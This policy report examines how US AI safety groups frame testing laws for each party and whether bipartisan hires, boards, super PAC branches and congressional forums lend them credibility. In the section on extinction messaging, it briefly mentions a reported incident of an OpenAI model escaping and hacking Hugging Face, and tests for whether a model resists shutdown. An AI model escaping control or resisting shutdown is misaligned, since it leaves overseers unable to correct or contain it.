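AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026) comes closest to testing this example. It gives the full wording of the institute's June survey, in which the same 1,007 likely voters answered several questions about testing or reviewing AI before release.

| What the question emphasized | All | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government tests for national security risks | 59% | 56% | 65% |
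| Formal review, as for other products that affect public safety | 65% | 64% | 66% |
| Review similar to that for new drugs | 68% | 76% | 64% |
| Company tests to stop bad actors from weaponizing AI | 71% | 72% | 72% |

Republicans in the survey were keener on security and Democrats were keener on reviewing AI like a drug, as a lobbyist would expect. The survey had only about 350 respondents from each party, so a gap of up to about ten points could be due to chance, and only the 12-point gap on drug-style review is larger. The AI Policy Institute overlooks this gap in its own report, where it describes an 11-point difference on export controls as the widest in the survey.

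The first and last questions in the table are both about security, yet Democratic support was 16 points higher on the last. One possible reason is that in the first, the federal government, then under Trump, would do the testing, while in the last, Congress would require companies to do it. Details such as who does the testing can matter as much as the frame.

In *Americans Want the White House to Safety Test AI*, the Institute for Family Studies compared two frames using a YouGov poll of 1,000 Americans on May 7, 2026. It found that 88% of voters wanted AI systems evaluated for national security and 87% for their effect on children and families. Trump and Harris voters supported both about equally. When the question presented testing as a White House proposal, 90% of Trump voters and 79% of Harris voters were in favor. The parties may therefore differ more over who proposes a rule than over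 which danger it addresses.

Republicans also accept arguments that lobbyists usually make to Democrats. ARI's *National Tracking Poll* (2026) surveyed 750 Republican voters in May and found that 82% agreed that Big Tech companies building powerful AI should not police themselves. It also found that 77% supported government testing for national security risks, in a question that said Trump was considering the idea.

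Advocates commissioned all these polls, and none randomly assigned people to different frames. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, came closer to a controlled comparison by testing 18 messages on 1,063 Americans in October 2025. Each person saw 15 random sets of four messages and, with actions such as signing a petition in mind, chose the most and least compelling in each set. Messages about jobs did best, followed by messages about children. Messages about existential risk did worst overall and were worst or second-worst with most groups. Messages about weapons of mass destruction appealed mainly to Trump voters and the oldest respondents. This method ranks messages but does not show that any of them changed someone's mind or led anyone to sign a petition.

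Other researchers have studied different frames. In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (2025), Brodeur, Cook and Valenta ran an online experiment with 2,142 Americans on how describing AI's environmental effects as good or bad influences the policies people prefer. FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) describes a project with 8,255 people on how to talk about AI's effects on society.

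There is little good evidence on how the four frames work with each party. No published experiment seems to have had Democrats and Republicans read about the same testing bill in randomly assigned frames, let alone congressional staff. Such a study of voters need not be expensive. Social Change Lab, a British research organization, budgeted $13,175 in *How to mobilize people on AI risk* to recruit participants for experiments in the United States and Britain, each comparing eight conditions.

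### National security and the race with China

The security frame has helped chip export controls most. These controls restrict sales of advanced AI chips to China and other rivals. AI Policy Institute's *Bipartisan Majorities Back Three AI Chip Security Bills, New AIPI Poll Finds* (2026) reports that 64% of 1,023 likely voters polled in June 2026 wanted to restrict chip sales when national security requires it, while 25% wanted to maximize exports. The frame also helped bring back government model testing that year, after Claude Mythos alarmed officials.

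Winning support for chip export controls does not necessarily make a testing law more likely. The controls reduce sales for chipmakers such as Nvidia but put no duty on American AI developers, so a senator can vote for every chip bill and still oppose testing.

A greater drawback is that competition with China is also the main argument for fewer rules. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that officials and AI companies use national-security language strategically to resist regulation. It quotes Ted Cruz's advice to "outrace them in innovation, not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations."

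A safety group can strengthen this argument by accident. In its June survey, the AI Policy Institute asked voters whether they preferred giving developers freedom to innovate or the combined goal of keeping AI from America's enemies and "maintaining America's strategic advantage". Voters chose the combined goal by 71% to 17%. Deregulators could cite the same result, because they say light rules preserve that advantage.

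Describing AI development as a race with China may also help to cause one. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that even if China is not racing now, it may feel compelled to start if people come to believe there is a race. This is plausible but hard to check, because it depends on how Chinese leaders interpret American politics.

Defenders of the security frame can reply that security experts worry about more than losing to China. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026) reports that in a survey supported by the Future of Life Institute, a majority of the national security professionals surveyed put the risk of an AI-caused catastrophe at or above what they would tolerate for the sake of AI leadership. In ARI's May poll, 77% of Republican voters said they would support Trump negotiating AI rules with China. A group could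 therefore argue for testing at home and an agreement abroad on security grounds, though it would have to explain how the United States could verify China's compliance.

### Children and chatbots

Child safety has produced the most cross-party bills. The GUARD Act, which Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Richard Blumenthal introduced in October 2025, would bar companies from offering AI companions to minors. In June 2026, Republican John Curtis and Democrat Adam Schiff proposed the SAFE KIDS Act, which would set federal rules for chatbot providers (Ripon Advance, *Bipartisan bill to protect children from AI chatbot harm sponsored by Curtis*, 2026). A month later, Democrat Andy Kim and Republican Jon Husted introduced a bill to stop chatbots from encouraging self-harm or engaging in romantic interactions with children (News 12, *Sens. Kim, Husted introduce bipartisan bill to regulate AI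 companion chatbots*, 2026).

In August a Senate committee approved four child-safety proposals, some of which cover AI chatbots. It approved one of them, the Kids Online Safety Act, unanimously, according to Hagen (2026), in *Senate panel approves Blumenthal's Kids Online Safety Act*. But several senators called the package the House had already passed "toothless", according to Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*. States have also been adding their own safeguards for minors, according to PYMNTS's *States Move Ahead with AI Safeguards for Minors* (2026).

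These bills do not address the dangers that concern groups focused on frontier AI risks. Banning chatbots from having romantic conversations with minors, for example, does not stop an adult from using the same model to design a pathogen.

If a safety group defends state AI laws mainly as protection for children, it could make frontier AI rules easier to override. The FRONTIER Act, for example, would spare state protections for minors but not new state rules for frontier developers. With an exemption like that, Congress could say it had met the group's concern while overriding the laws the group cares about most.

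Popular bills also attract companies that want to shape them. *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* (McQue, 2026) reports that technology companies have tried to write state chatbot rules that exempt some of their key products.

Others object to the bills themselves. Ambrose (2026), writing for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, counts nearly 100 state chatbot bills in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* and says many copy ineffective social media rules, such as age verification and blanket bans. Ambrose warns against "moral panic" and prefers parental controls and safeguards against documented harms. Age checks also worry civil liberties groups, whose help a safety group may need to oppose preemption.

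### Consumer protection and Big Tech

Advocates can use the consumer frame for transparency laws, such as California's SB 53, and for proposals to make AI companies liable for harm. The frame also suits the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bill from Republican Chuck Grassley and Democrat Chris Coons that would protect employees who report safety risks. In its June survey, the AI Policy Institute found that 68% of Democrats and 70% of Republicans supported the bill. Distrust of large companies is one of the few attitudes that left-wing and conservative populists share.

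The comparison with medicines is less reliable. Some of Trump's officials have used it. The Institute for Family Studies reports that Kevin Hassett, who directs the National Economic Council, said AI models should be released only when "proven safe, just like an FDA drug". But the comparison brings to mind a large federal agency and years of paperwork, which may be why it divided the parties more than the other three descriptions of testing in the June survey.

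Consumer law can also miss catastrophic risk. Liability rules usually make a company pay for the harm its product causes. After an engineered pandemic, the damages could exceed everything the company owns, and most of the victims might never have used its product. A company that would go bankrupt at $50 billion in damages has no further financial reason to prevent $5 trillion in damages. Transparency rules don't necessarily prevent the harm either, because a company can publish an accurate report on a dangerous model and release it anyway.

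### Different messages for different audiences

Anton Leicht, who writes about AI politics, argues in *AI Safety Policy Can't Go On Like This* that tailoring messages to each party has mostly stopped working. He says it worked in 2023, when politicians knew little about AI and an advocate could talk about national security to a conservative and about reining in Big Tech to a liberal. By early 2025, he says, an aide could search online for an expert's position on SB 1047.

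Leicht also expected little from renaming AI safety "AI security" while asking for the same laws, because "people aren't that stupid". On this view, a group that wants Republican support has to drop some of its old demands. This fits costly signaling theory, since any group can change its vocabulary without giving anything up. A new name may still protect officials from political criticism while they continue the same work, as when the government's testing body kept evaluating models after "safety" was removed from its title.

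Language tailored to one party can put off the other. One question in ARI's poll of Republicans said that "Donald Trump could sit across the table from China and force them" to accept American rules on AI. ARI would be unlikely to use that wording in a letter to a progressive senator such as Bernie Sanders. But it published the question, so a Democratic aide who dislikes the wording cannot say that ARI hid it.

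A group can defend sending different messages to each party if they all describe the same bill and the group would not mind either party reading all of them. It could not defend telling a Republican office that a rule was only about terrorists while telling its donors that the rule was a first step toward a pause. It is safer to publish every reason for a proposal and change only their order for each audience.

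### Should a group lead with extinction?

Trippenbach and colleagues give three psychological reasons not to. People avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and find it hard to engage with dangers unlike anything in their own lives. The researchers also point to Google searches for "AI regulation", which stayed near zero until news of suicides linked to AI chatbots spread in August 2025.

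Some people who fear extinction accept this advice. John Sherman of the AI Risk Network says extinction is his main concern, but he wants to "take side roads to get to the destination", such as parents' worries and local data centers, according to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*.

The best evidence on how to reach conservatives comes from focus groups in July and August 2026, where liberal and conservative men and women rated messages as they heard them. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that the first script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei. Liberals found these fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. The second script replaced them with the story of OpenAI's escape, including the hacking of Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. Participants no longer found catastrophic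 risk implausible, and many were horrified.

Engagious does not give the number of participants or name a client, and it also changed other parts of the script, so this evidence is suggestive at best. It recommends describing current harms first, then the escape, and only then catastrophe and regulation. In the first round, participants supported all six proposed policies whether or not they worried about catastrophe. If that holds more widely, a group can win voters' support for testing without convincing them that AI could kill everyone.

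Leicht's reason for keeping extinction in view is his fear that a movement that takes up everyone's concerns will become an "omnicause", and that existential risk will then drop out of the laws it helps to pass. Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First told Transformer that Congress will act on AI anyway and that safety advocates will lose out if they stay away from politics. The chatbot bills support both arguments, because organized parents have won Congress's attention and the resulting bills mostly ignore catastrophic risk.

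Groups that speak plainly about extinction can still form alliances. PauseAI UK marched with Pull the Plug, a group focused on AI's existing harms, and each supplied about half of the organizations' representation. *One year of PauseAI UK* calls the march the largest protest devoted to AI risks, but it drew only around 300 people. In a post on an effective altruism forum, Wilson sees a danger in leaving the subject to others, citing the OpenAI board dispute, which the media covered as a corporate drama instead of a question of AI risk.

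Rights groups have long feared that talk of extinction would distract people from present harms. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested this in three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Headlines about existential risk made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale in two of the experiments. One experiment found weak evidence that the headlines also made immediate harms seem less serious, but a larger one found no such effect. The researchers did not report results by party.

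Warning people about AI's risks may not win their support for a particular kind of law. In the survey behind *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, people who saw AI as a high risk preferred rules that put safety before innovation more strongly than others did, but differed from them much less on whether governments or companies should do the regulating.

Polls measure what voters believe about extinction risk, while message tests measure what moves them to act, so the two can seem to disagree. In June, 84% of voters told the AI Policy Institute that losing control of AI was a serious risk that Congress should address, with Democrats and Republicans only five points apart. A person can believe this and still be more likely to sign a petition about jobs. The message test also took place before the Hugging Face incident, so it may understate how much catastrophic risk would move people now.

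A group can probably leave extinction risk out of a thirty-second advertisement, but a memo to the staff who draft the bill should include it. Those staff need to know why the tests should check whether a model resists being switched off.

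## Do cross-party hires, boards and separate party branches make a group credible?

Recruiting people from both parties can help a group get a hearing, but it is weak evidence of independence, because any group with money can hire a lobbyist from the other party. It is stronger evidence when the recruits can change what the group asks for and the group gives something up by granting them that power.

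| Arrangement | What it costs the group | Can the recruits change its policies? |
|---|---|---|
| Outside lobbyists from the other party | Fees | Rarely, since clients set the position |
| Senior staff from the other party | Salaries and internal arguments | Sometimes, if they help write proposals |
| Advisory board | Very little | No |
| Governing board | Some control over the group | Yes, because it can replace the chief executive |
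| Separate branch for each party | Money for both parties, and the anger of partisan donors | Only if the branch controls its own budget and positions |
| Relaunch under one party | Allies in the other party | Yes |

### Hires and lobbyists

One of ARI's two in-house lobbyists in 2024 had worked for Democrats and the other under Republicans. According to ProPublica's *Lobbying by AMERICANS FOR RESPONSIBLE INNOVATION*, Douglass Calidas had been chief of staff to Amy Klobuchar and chief counsel to Joe Manchin, both Democratic senators at the time. Satya Thallam had been a senior counselor in the White House budget office and chief economist of the Senate Homeland Security Committee, both under Republicans.

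ARI's outside lobbying leaned further toward Democrats. A second ProPublica entry under the same title lists Patrick Hayes, a former chief of staff to Manchin, and Lisa Kountoupes, who handled relations with the House for the Clinton White House. By early 2026, according to the political data company Legis1, ARI had paid $600,000 to the firm that bears Kountoupes's name, $240,000 to Mindset Advocacy and $140,000 to Navigators Global. One of Navigators Global's founders, Cesar Conda, was chief of staff to the Republican Marco Rubio. The fees do not show which lobbyists did the work, and a firm whose founders come from one party may employ people from both.

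ARI has worked successfully with Republicans. According to Longterm Wiki, a partly machine-compiled reference site, it co-organized a letter against a federal ban on state AI regulation, signed by 130 Republican state lawmakers, 129 Democrats and one independent. Such an even split probably took deliberate recruiting in both parties. But Republican state lawmakers already had reasons to defend their own laws, and nothing connects their signatures to a particular hire.

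The Center for AI Policy, a small, now-closed nonprofit that wanted Congress to legislate against catastrophic risks, also used lobbyists from both parties. ProPublica's *Lobbying by Center for Artificial Intelligence Policy* lists Cristina Antelo, a former fellow at a Senate Democratic committee, and Mark Williams, who had been chief of staff to two House Republicans. The executive director deferred to experienced Capitol Hill hires on tactics, but they had much less say over the goal because the center existed to pursue it.

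A hired lobbyist usually has little power to change a group's main demand. A good one can tell the group that its bill will fail in committee, or that a Republican office will stop reading at the word "licensing". The group may then change the bill, but it can easily replace a lobbyist who advises it to drop its main demand.

### Mixed boards at security institutes

National security institutes have recruited from both parties for much longer than AI safety groups have. Michèle Flournoy and Kurt Campbell, who both later served in the Obama administration, founded the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) in 2007. Richard Fontaine, a former adviser to the Republican senator John McCain, became its chief executive in 2019. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, started the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP) in 2021 to work on technology and competition with China. Its early board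 included Flournoy and two Republicans: Mac Thornberry, who had chaired the House Armed Services Committee, and Nadia Schadlow, a deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term.

A nonprofit's governing board can dismiss its chief executive and reject its budget, while an advisory board's members can only complain or resign. The threat of resignation still gives advisers some influence, because a former committee chairman who quit over partisanship would embarrass the nonprofit in front of the officials it most wants to reach. But both kinds of board have limited power over a founder who also funds the nonprofit.

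These boards also bring together people who already agreed on a good deal. Flournoy and Thornberry belong to different parties, but both spent much of their careers working on how to keep the US military ahead of its rivals. Their presence may reassure a Republican on the Armed Services Committee, but it would do little to reassure Steve Bannon's audience, which distrusts both the security establishment and billionaires from Google. A board can therefore balance the parties while leaving out the populists who helped defeat the 2025 moratorium on state AI laws.

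No one seems to have published a test of whether institutes with bipartisan boards get more invitations from either party. Security institutes have good access to both parties, but they also offer expertise that officials want, so their boards may explain only a little of that access.

### Public First: one network, two parties

Former congressmen Brad Carson and Chris Stewart founded the Public First network together in 2025 and run its Democratic and Republican super PACs, respectively. Roll Call (2026) reported that they hoped to raise $50 million. By the end of June 2026 they said they had raised $80 million, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). The nonprofit Public First Action and a small bipartisan super PAC raise money and pass much of it to the Democratic and Republican super PACs.

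With this structure, Stewart can talk to Republicans without having to defend what Carson says to Democrats. Stewart also has his own history with the issue. In KSL's *The national AI policy showdown is being decided in Utah's backyard*, he traces his interest to the House Intelligence Committee, where he saw the risks of AI as the committee approved its use in military intelligence. He lists his three priorities as privacy, protecting children, and testing models before release. Testing before release is the safety camp's central demand, and a Republican who came to support it through classified briefings is harder to dismiss than one hired to argue for it.

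At first, most of the disclosed money went to the Democratic branch. Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026) reports that the bipartisan super PAC raised about $3.4 million between April and June and sent $3.3 million of it to Carson's Jobs and Democracy PAC. Public First Action gave the same PAC nearly $10 million more. The Democratic branch received about $13 million in those three months, more than Stewart's Defending Our Values PAC had raised by the end of September. Jobs and Democracy PAC spent much of the money on Alex Bores's primary in New York.

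In July, Public First Action announced a $15 million project for Republicans. It began with more than $7 million of advertising for Senators Josh Hawley, Tom Cotton and Ashley Moody and Representative Byron Donalds. The group also planned to poll conservatives and to advertise for a dozen Republicans who had backed tighter control of semiconductors and other sensitive technology. Some of the planned advertisements were for members who had worked to keep preemption out of the annual defense bill. Public First Action can buy such advertisements itself, so the Republican super PAC's accounts understate the network's spending on Republicans.

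The $15 million for Republicans was more convincing than hiring lobbyists, because a front for Democrats would not want to spend that much on the other party. It is weaker evidence, though, because Hawley was not up for election in 2026, so praising him could not have made Democrats lose a seat that year. Public First's main known funder, Anthropic, also had business reasons to want Republican allies, since it was in open conflict with a Republican administration.

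The project also rewarded Republicans for positions the network already held. The network had long wanted chip controls and opposed preemption without strong federal rules. Stewart may have influenced which issues the Republican branch emphasized, but there is no public example of the network giving up a demand because he objected.

### Leading the Future's party arms

The industry's network used this design first. One of Leading the Future's two leaders, Josh Vlasto, worked for the Democrats Chuck Schumer and Andrew Cuomo. The other, Zac Moffatt, co-founded the Republican consulting firm Targeted Victory. Transformer's *The GOP consultancy at the heart of the industry’s AI fight* found that Nathan Leamer, who runs the affiliated nonprofit Build American AI, and Jill Barclay, its nominal president, had also worked for Targeted Victory.

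Vlasto co-leads the group and presumably has more power than a contract lobbyist. A critic could still describe it as a Republican operation fronted by a Democrat, much as conservatives describe safety groups as Democratic operations that hire a few Republicans.

The partisan balance of Leading the Future's spending also varied by date and place. Texas Tribune (2026) reported that by mid-March 2026 it had supported only Republicans in Texas, although it had promised to support both parties nationally. In the second quarter it gave its Democratic and Republican arms equal sums. Meta also said it would support both parties, but one of its own super PACs, to which it gave $45 million, appeared to favor Republicans, according to Popular Information's *AI industry taps January 6 operative to run $100 million campaign*. The same article reports that Leading the Future pledged $5 million for Donalds's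 campaign for governor of Florida, reportedly to improve its relations with the White House. Public First Action was also advertising for Donalds, so support for him is weak evidence of which network is closer to Republicans.

Separate party branches can run messages that would discredit a single group. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) examined more than 300 online video campaigns. In Utah, Leading the Future's Democratic arm, Think Big, praised the candidate Ben McAdams for having "fought back against MAGA". In Texas, an AI super PAC ran an advertisement calling the Republican Chris Gober a "MAGA warrior". Few voters would see both advertisements, but a reporter or rival could easily compare them in Google's public advertising archive.

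Partisan moves can also alienate donors. Gerut (2024), in *Tech billionaire Ron Conway blindsided by crypto allies*, reports that Conway, a Democratic investor, cut ties with the cryptocurrency super PAC Fairshake in 2024 after it said it would support the Republican running against Senator Sherrod Brown. Conway then helped fund Leading the Future, where Vlasto, also a Fairshake spokesperson, was working. By October 2026, a Conway employee was saying that Conway regretted that gift as well. Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*, conclude that the group courted donors from both parties and then alienated them with partisan moves. They write for Transformer, whose main funder, Coefficient Giving, also supports AI safety groups, but Conway's break with Fairshake and his reported regret over funding Leading the Future fit their account.

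### How Humans First began

Humans First tried to keep left and right in one organization and gave up within weeks of its public launch. The idea came partly from Joe Allen, who covered technology for Steve Bannon's *War Room* podcast. Allen objects to transhumanism, the belief that technology can take people beyond human limits, and by May 2025 he was summing up his view as "Humans First". He thought the safety movement's warnings could help build a popular movement, though he did not share its fear of collective ruin.

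That year Allen met Oliver Zhang and Dan Hendrycks, who run the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit that works on catastrophic risk. They began discussing a new group in the summer, according to Transformer's *The Jan 6 organizer getting conservatives riled up about AI*. In January 2026 Zhang and a CAIS colleague, Arunim Agarwal, incorporated what became Humans First, and CAIS lent it money to get started.

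The group called itself nonpartisan and had separate coalitions for the left and the right. Alexander McCoy, a former Marine who had helped organize events for Kamala Harris, led the left. CAIS staff asked around for someone for the right, and Brendan Steinhauser, a former Tea Party organizer who leads another safety group, the Alliance for Secure AI, recommended Amy Kremer.

Kremer was a prominent figure in the Tea Party, the conservative protest movement that began in 2009, and later co-founded Women for Trump. She helped organize the rally that preceded the January 6, 2021 attack on the Capitol but did not take part in the attack. Steinhauser valued her ability to draw crowds.

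In March 2026, about 75 people met in a Manhattan church hall to hear the group's case. NBC News Clone's *MAGA and progressives unite to push back on big AI*, an unofficial copy of an NBC News report, describes engineers from AI companies sitting with neighbors worried about electricity prices. Jeremy Ornstein, a former organizer for the climate group Sunrise Movement, opened the meeting. At that point, the group was mainly campaigning to get politicians to refuse money from AI companies and their investors.

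Fewer than a hundred people attended the meeting. Half an hour in, David Sacks, then the White House AI czar, shared an essay by the conservative writer Jordan Schachtel and called Humans First "a censorship power play". The post drew more than 21 million views, and Elon Musk called the essay "troubling".

### The relaunch under Kremer

A month later, Humans First announced that it was now an organization of "grassroots conservatives" chaired by Kremer. She told the Washington Examiner that a joint movement had been a great idea in theory, but that "the left and the right operate in completely different ways" and even use different vocabulary (*From effective altruists to MAGA*, 2026). She told Transformer that activists need the trust of their own side, and that official ties to opponents make it harder to earn.

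Transformer's reporting suggests that attacks from conservatives also played a large part. Both explanations can be true, because if conservatives did not trust a group with liberal partners, the attacks were one reason the partnership could not work.

The change led some founders to leave Humans First. Allen left because he did not want to join either political side, and McCoy left after helping to set up the left coalition as a separate organization. Kremer's side hired six advisers and staff, most of them from Trump's movement. Chris Barron had represented the 2016 Trump campaign in the media, Sarah Makin had been an adviser in Trump's first administration, and Cathy Latham had signed an alternate certificate declaring that Trump won Georgia in 2020.

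On May 18 the group published a letter from more than 60 Trump allies asking the president to require testing and government approval of the most powerful models. Axios' *60+ MAGA allies tell Trump to vet AI before release* (2026) reports that the signers compared such models to nuclear systems and aviation. More than 30 were pastors, according to The Washington Stand's *The MAGA Revolt Against AI Reveals a Deeper Battle Over Authority* (2026). The Decoder's *MAGA-aligned groups want government oversight of frontier AI models* lists Steinhauser and Jason Van Beek of the Future of Life Institute among the signers, so a few already worked for safety organizations. Bannon and the pastors did not, and a safety group would have struggled to recruit them under its own name.

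The letter asked for more than the administration was willing to give. Even officials who wanted to test models had backed away from requiring government approval. In August a source told Axios that no one in Humans First had "any access, visibility, or influence in the White House at all" (*AI scrambles the political map*, 2026). Barron replied that the president would come to understand what his base wanted. The unnamed source had reason to belittle the group, because they were in contact with an administration it was criticizing. The group also still had some access in Congress after its relaunch, since Kremer was meeting lawmakers there as late as July 22.

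Having a conservative chair did not satisfy all conservatives either. In *Fake MAGA?*, an article in the conservative Daily Wire, Berrien accused the group of posing as conservative while using a left-wing network to organize protests against data centers. Leamer, of Build American AI, mocked Kremer as someone good at "storming buildings". Kremer's record gave her credibility with Trump's most loyal supporters, but it also made her easier for business-minded Republicans to attack.

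Humans First's politics also worried some progressives, who wrote to the local organizer, Renee Spaziani, before a July protest the group co-hosted in Kenilworth, New Jersey. Spaziani had not known about Kremer's part in January 6 and said her own concern was the data center.

Kremer's influence on policy is clearer than that of any other recruit discussed here. Under her, the group shifted its focus from campaign money to data centers. In October it published an "America First AI Policy" that included export controls and visa restrictions (Gold, 2026, *Conservative AI safety group proposes export controls, visa restrictions*). The safety movement also supports export controls, but visa restrictions are not an obvious demand for an AI safety nonprofit to come up with, and they would offend many of the engineers and liberal donors who support its work.

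### Was Humans First astroturf?

Schachtel made the fullest case in The Dossier's *Astroturf and EA Dollars*, arguing that CAIS staff had set up the group without publicizing their jobs there, that CAIS had received more than $12 million from Coefficient Giving, and that the group's early Instagram account showed mostly employees of organizations close to effective altruism. He later added that an authentic movement cannot change its ideology, but "you can change the wrapper on a product".

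Kremer answered that she was "not for sale." She said Humans First had taken no money from Dustin Moskovitz, Coefficient Giving's main funder, and that he had not given to CAIS for several years. She also said Humans First was already separate from CAIS when she joined.

The public record supports part of her answer. Humans First was its own legal entity from January, and there is no evidence that Moskovitz gave to it directly. But Open Philanthropy, as his foundation was then called, gave CAIS more than $10.5 million fairly recently, between November 2022 and early 2024. Humans First is also not fully separate from CAIS, which lent it start-up money. Kremer acknowledged to Transformer that the group had not repaid the loan, and would not give the amount.

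Whether this amounts to astroturf depends on what Humans First hid. Ornstein told NBC about the loan and CAIS's role as early as the March meeting, so neither was secret for long. The stronger complaint is that "grassroots" is the wrong word, since professional safety advocates chose the structure, supplied the first money and looked for a conservative leader.

The protesters were real, and Logan Dobson of Targeted Victory was apparently wrong to claim that photographs showed AI-generated ones. In Kenilworth, more than 30 people marched through smoke and heavy rain. The protesters Transformer interviewed included Democrats and Republicans, and most knew little about Humans First. This is good evidence that locals were angry about a data center, but not that Humans First has a conservative membership.

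Some accusers also had interests to declare. Transformer identifies Schachtel as a policy adviser to Innovation Council Action, a pro-AI political group, and Leamer works for the industry's own campaign. Groups that were conservative from the start avoid the charge of having rebranded, though they can still expect questions about who funds them. Axios' *New conservative group launches push for tougher AI rules* (2026) covered the launch of one such group, the Alliance for a Better Future, in March.

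### Do groups hire Republicans for cover?

The Bull Moose Project, which tallied donations by effective altruists and people behind Anthropic, claimed that their network had hired half a dozen lobbyists and firms with Republican connections "to provide them cover". It said the staff, donors and policies behind these hires remained overwhelmingly Democratic.

The donor records are the best support for this claim. By Bull Moose Project's count, Moskovitz gave $135 million in political donations, all to Democrats. The lobbying records offer some support, since ARI paid Kountoupes's firm more than four times as much as it paid Navigators Global.

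The staffing evidence is mixed. ARI has a Democratic president and had an in-house lobbyist from each side, while Humans First now has an almost entirely pro-Trump staff. The Bull Moose Project claims that these organizations have "blocked the hiring of Republicans". The hiring of Thallam, Williams and Kremer shows there was no general ban, but it does not rule out bias in filling other jobs.

The claim about policy is the weakest. Most Republican voters and Bannon support testing advanced models, so testing is not simply a Democratic demand that needs a Republican to promote it.

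Even complete records would not show why a group hired someone. In 2026 Republicans ran the White House and Congress, so any competent lobbying operation would have wanted to hire Republicans, whether it wanted their advice or only their contacts. Leading the Future could likewise have hired Democrats for either reason.

After January 2027, when Republicans lose their committee chairs, it will be easier to tell whether a group hired Republicans only for access. A group that did will be tempted to replace them with Democrats. One that keeps them in senior jobs will have a better claim to be bipartisan, though this won't prove it, because most bills will still need votes from a few Republican senators. The first useful evidence will be the lobbying reports for January to March, due in April.

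## What do bipartisan forums, task forces and caucuses in Congress give policy groups?

Bipartisan forums, task forces and caucuses in Congress let a policy group meet members of both parties together, and they prepare some of those members to write bills. So far they have led to almost no law on frontier AI. In 2026, members who had taken part in them produced several serious bills, but some AI safety groups opposed the most evenly bipartisan one as too weak.

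### Who invites whom

A committee normally has to approve a bill before it reaches the floor. At a committee hearing, the majority party picks most of the witnesses and the minority picks at least one, so an invitation to testify usually shows only that one party wants to hear from a group. Bipartisan forums, task forces and caucuses have hosts from both parties, but they cannot amend a bill.

| Venue | Who sets it up | Who chooses the speakers | What it can produce |
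|---|---|---|---|
| Committee hearing | The committee's chair | Each party, but mostly the majority | A public record and, later, an amended bill |
| Leaders' forum | Party leaders or senators they trust | The hosts | Recommendations |
| Task force | Party leaders, who appoint its members | The co-chairs | A report |
| Caucus | Any members who want one | The co-chairs | Briefings, letters and endorsements of bills |

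Either host of a joint event can object to a guest, so an invitation suggests that both parties find the group acceptable, though not that either agrees with it. An invitation is weaker evidence when the guest list is long, because the hosts may have invited the group to balance another guest or to avoid complaints about leaving it out.

Often a caucus produces only a letter. On September 24, 2026, as Trump met China's president, Xi Jinping, the Problem Solvers Caucus (2026), a group of House members from both parties, published a letter asking Trump to lead international efforts on AI safety standards. The caucus also asked for closer coordination with China on testing and incident reporting, and clear consequences for AI-enabled attacks on critical infrastructure. The letter is not binding, but a policy group that favors talks with China can show it to a Republican office as proof that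 some Republicans want talks too.

### The Senate's Insight Forums

Chuck Schumer held nine AI Insight Forums between September and December 2023 with Heinrich, Rounds and Young, the bipartisan trio he relied on for AI legislation. More than 150 people spoke at them. Each session after the first had its own subject, such as jobs, elections, copyright or national security.

About a dozen of the 22 guests at the first forum were current or former heads of technology companies, including Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and Sam Altman. Most of the others came from unions, civil rights groups, trade associations and research. Later sessions had a wider mix of guests.

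Schumer's forums were closed to the public, and at the first one senators could not question the guests directly. Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, objected to letting the heads of large companies advise senators in private. Supporters argued that people speak more frankly without cameras. Schumer's office published written statements from participants, so a group could make its position public, but outsiders could not see which arguments senators took seriously.

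AI safety groups got to make their case at the eighth forum, whose title included "Guarding Against Doomsday Scenarios". The guests included Malo Bourgon, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Martin Casado of Andreessen Horowitz, which opposes most of what the institute wants. The hosts, who came from both parties, evidently considered extinction a respectable subject for senators to discuss, but the invitation gave Bourgon no advantage over Casado.

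The four senators published their conclusions in May 2024 as a roadmap for the Senate's committees. They asked for at least $32 billion a year for non-defense AI research by 2026. They were much less definite about frontier safety, asking committees to work out when the government should require tests of a model before release. Civil society groups responded with a "shadow report" that accused the senators of favoring industry. Because the senators had left the legislation to the committees, a group that had spent months preparing for the forums had to start again with the committee chairs.

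### The House task force

In February 2024, Speaker Mike Johnson and the Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, each appointed 12 members to a task force on AI. Republican Jay Obernolte chaired it, and Democrat Ted Lieu was co-chair. The task force consulted more than 100 experts from companies, universities, government and elsewhere. In December it published a report of over 250 pages with 66 findings and 89 recommendations.

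Each party had the same number of members, so neither could outvote the other, which helps explain why the report was cautious. The members recommended that Congress regulate AI in small steps and rely on the agencies that already oversee each industry. On preemption, they described the benefits and drawbacks of overriding state laws and recommended only that Congress study existing regulations. Supporters and opponents of preemption could both accept that recommendation, but five months later the House voted for a moratorium on state AI laws.

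The timing also hurt the chances of quick legislation. The task force published its report about two weeks before that Congress ended, and the task force ended with that Congress.

### What became law

Congress never came close to providing the $32 billion a year. In 2024, committees in both chambers approved bills to give the government's AI testing body a basis in law, but neither chamber voted on them. The Commerce Department could therefore rename the body in 2025 without asking Congress. In June 2026, legislators were still proposing to write it into law, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026).

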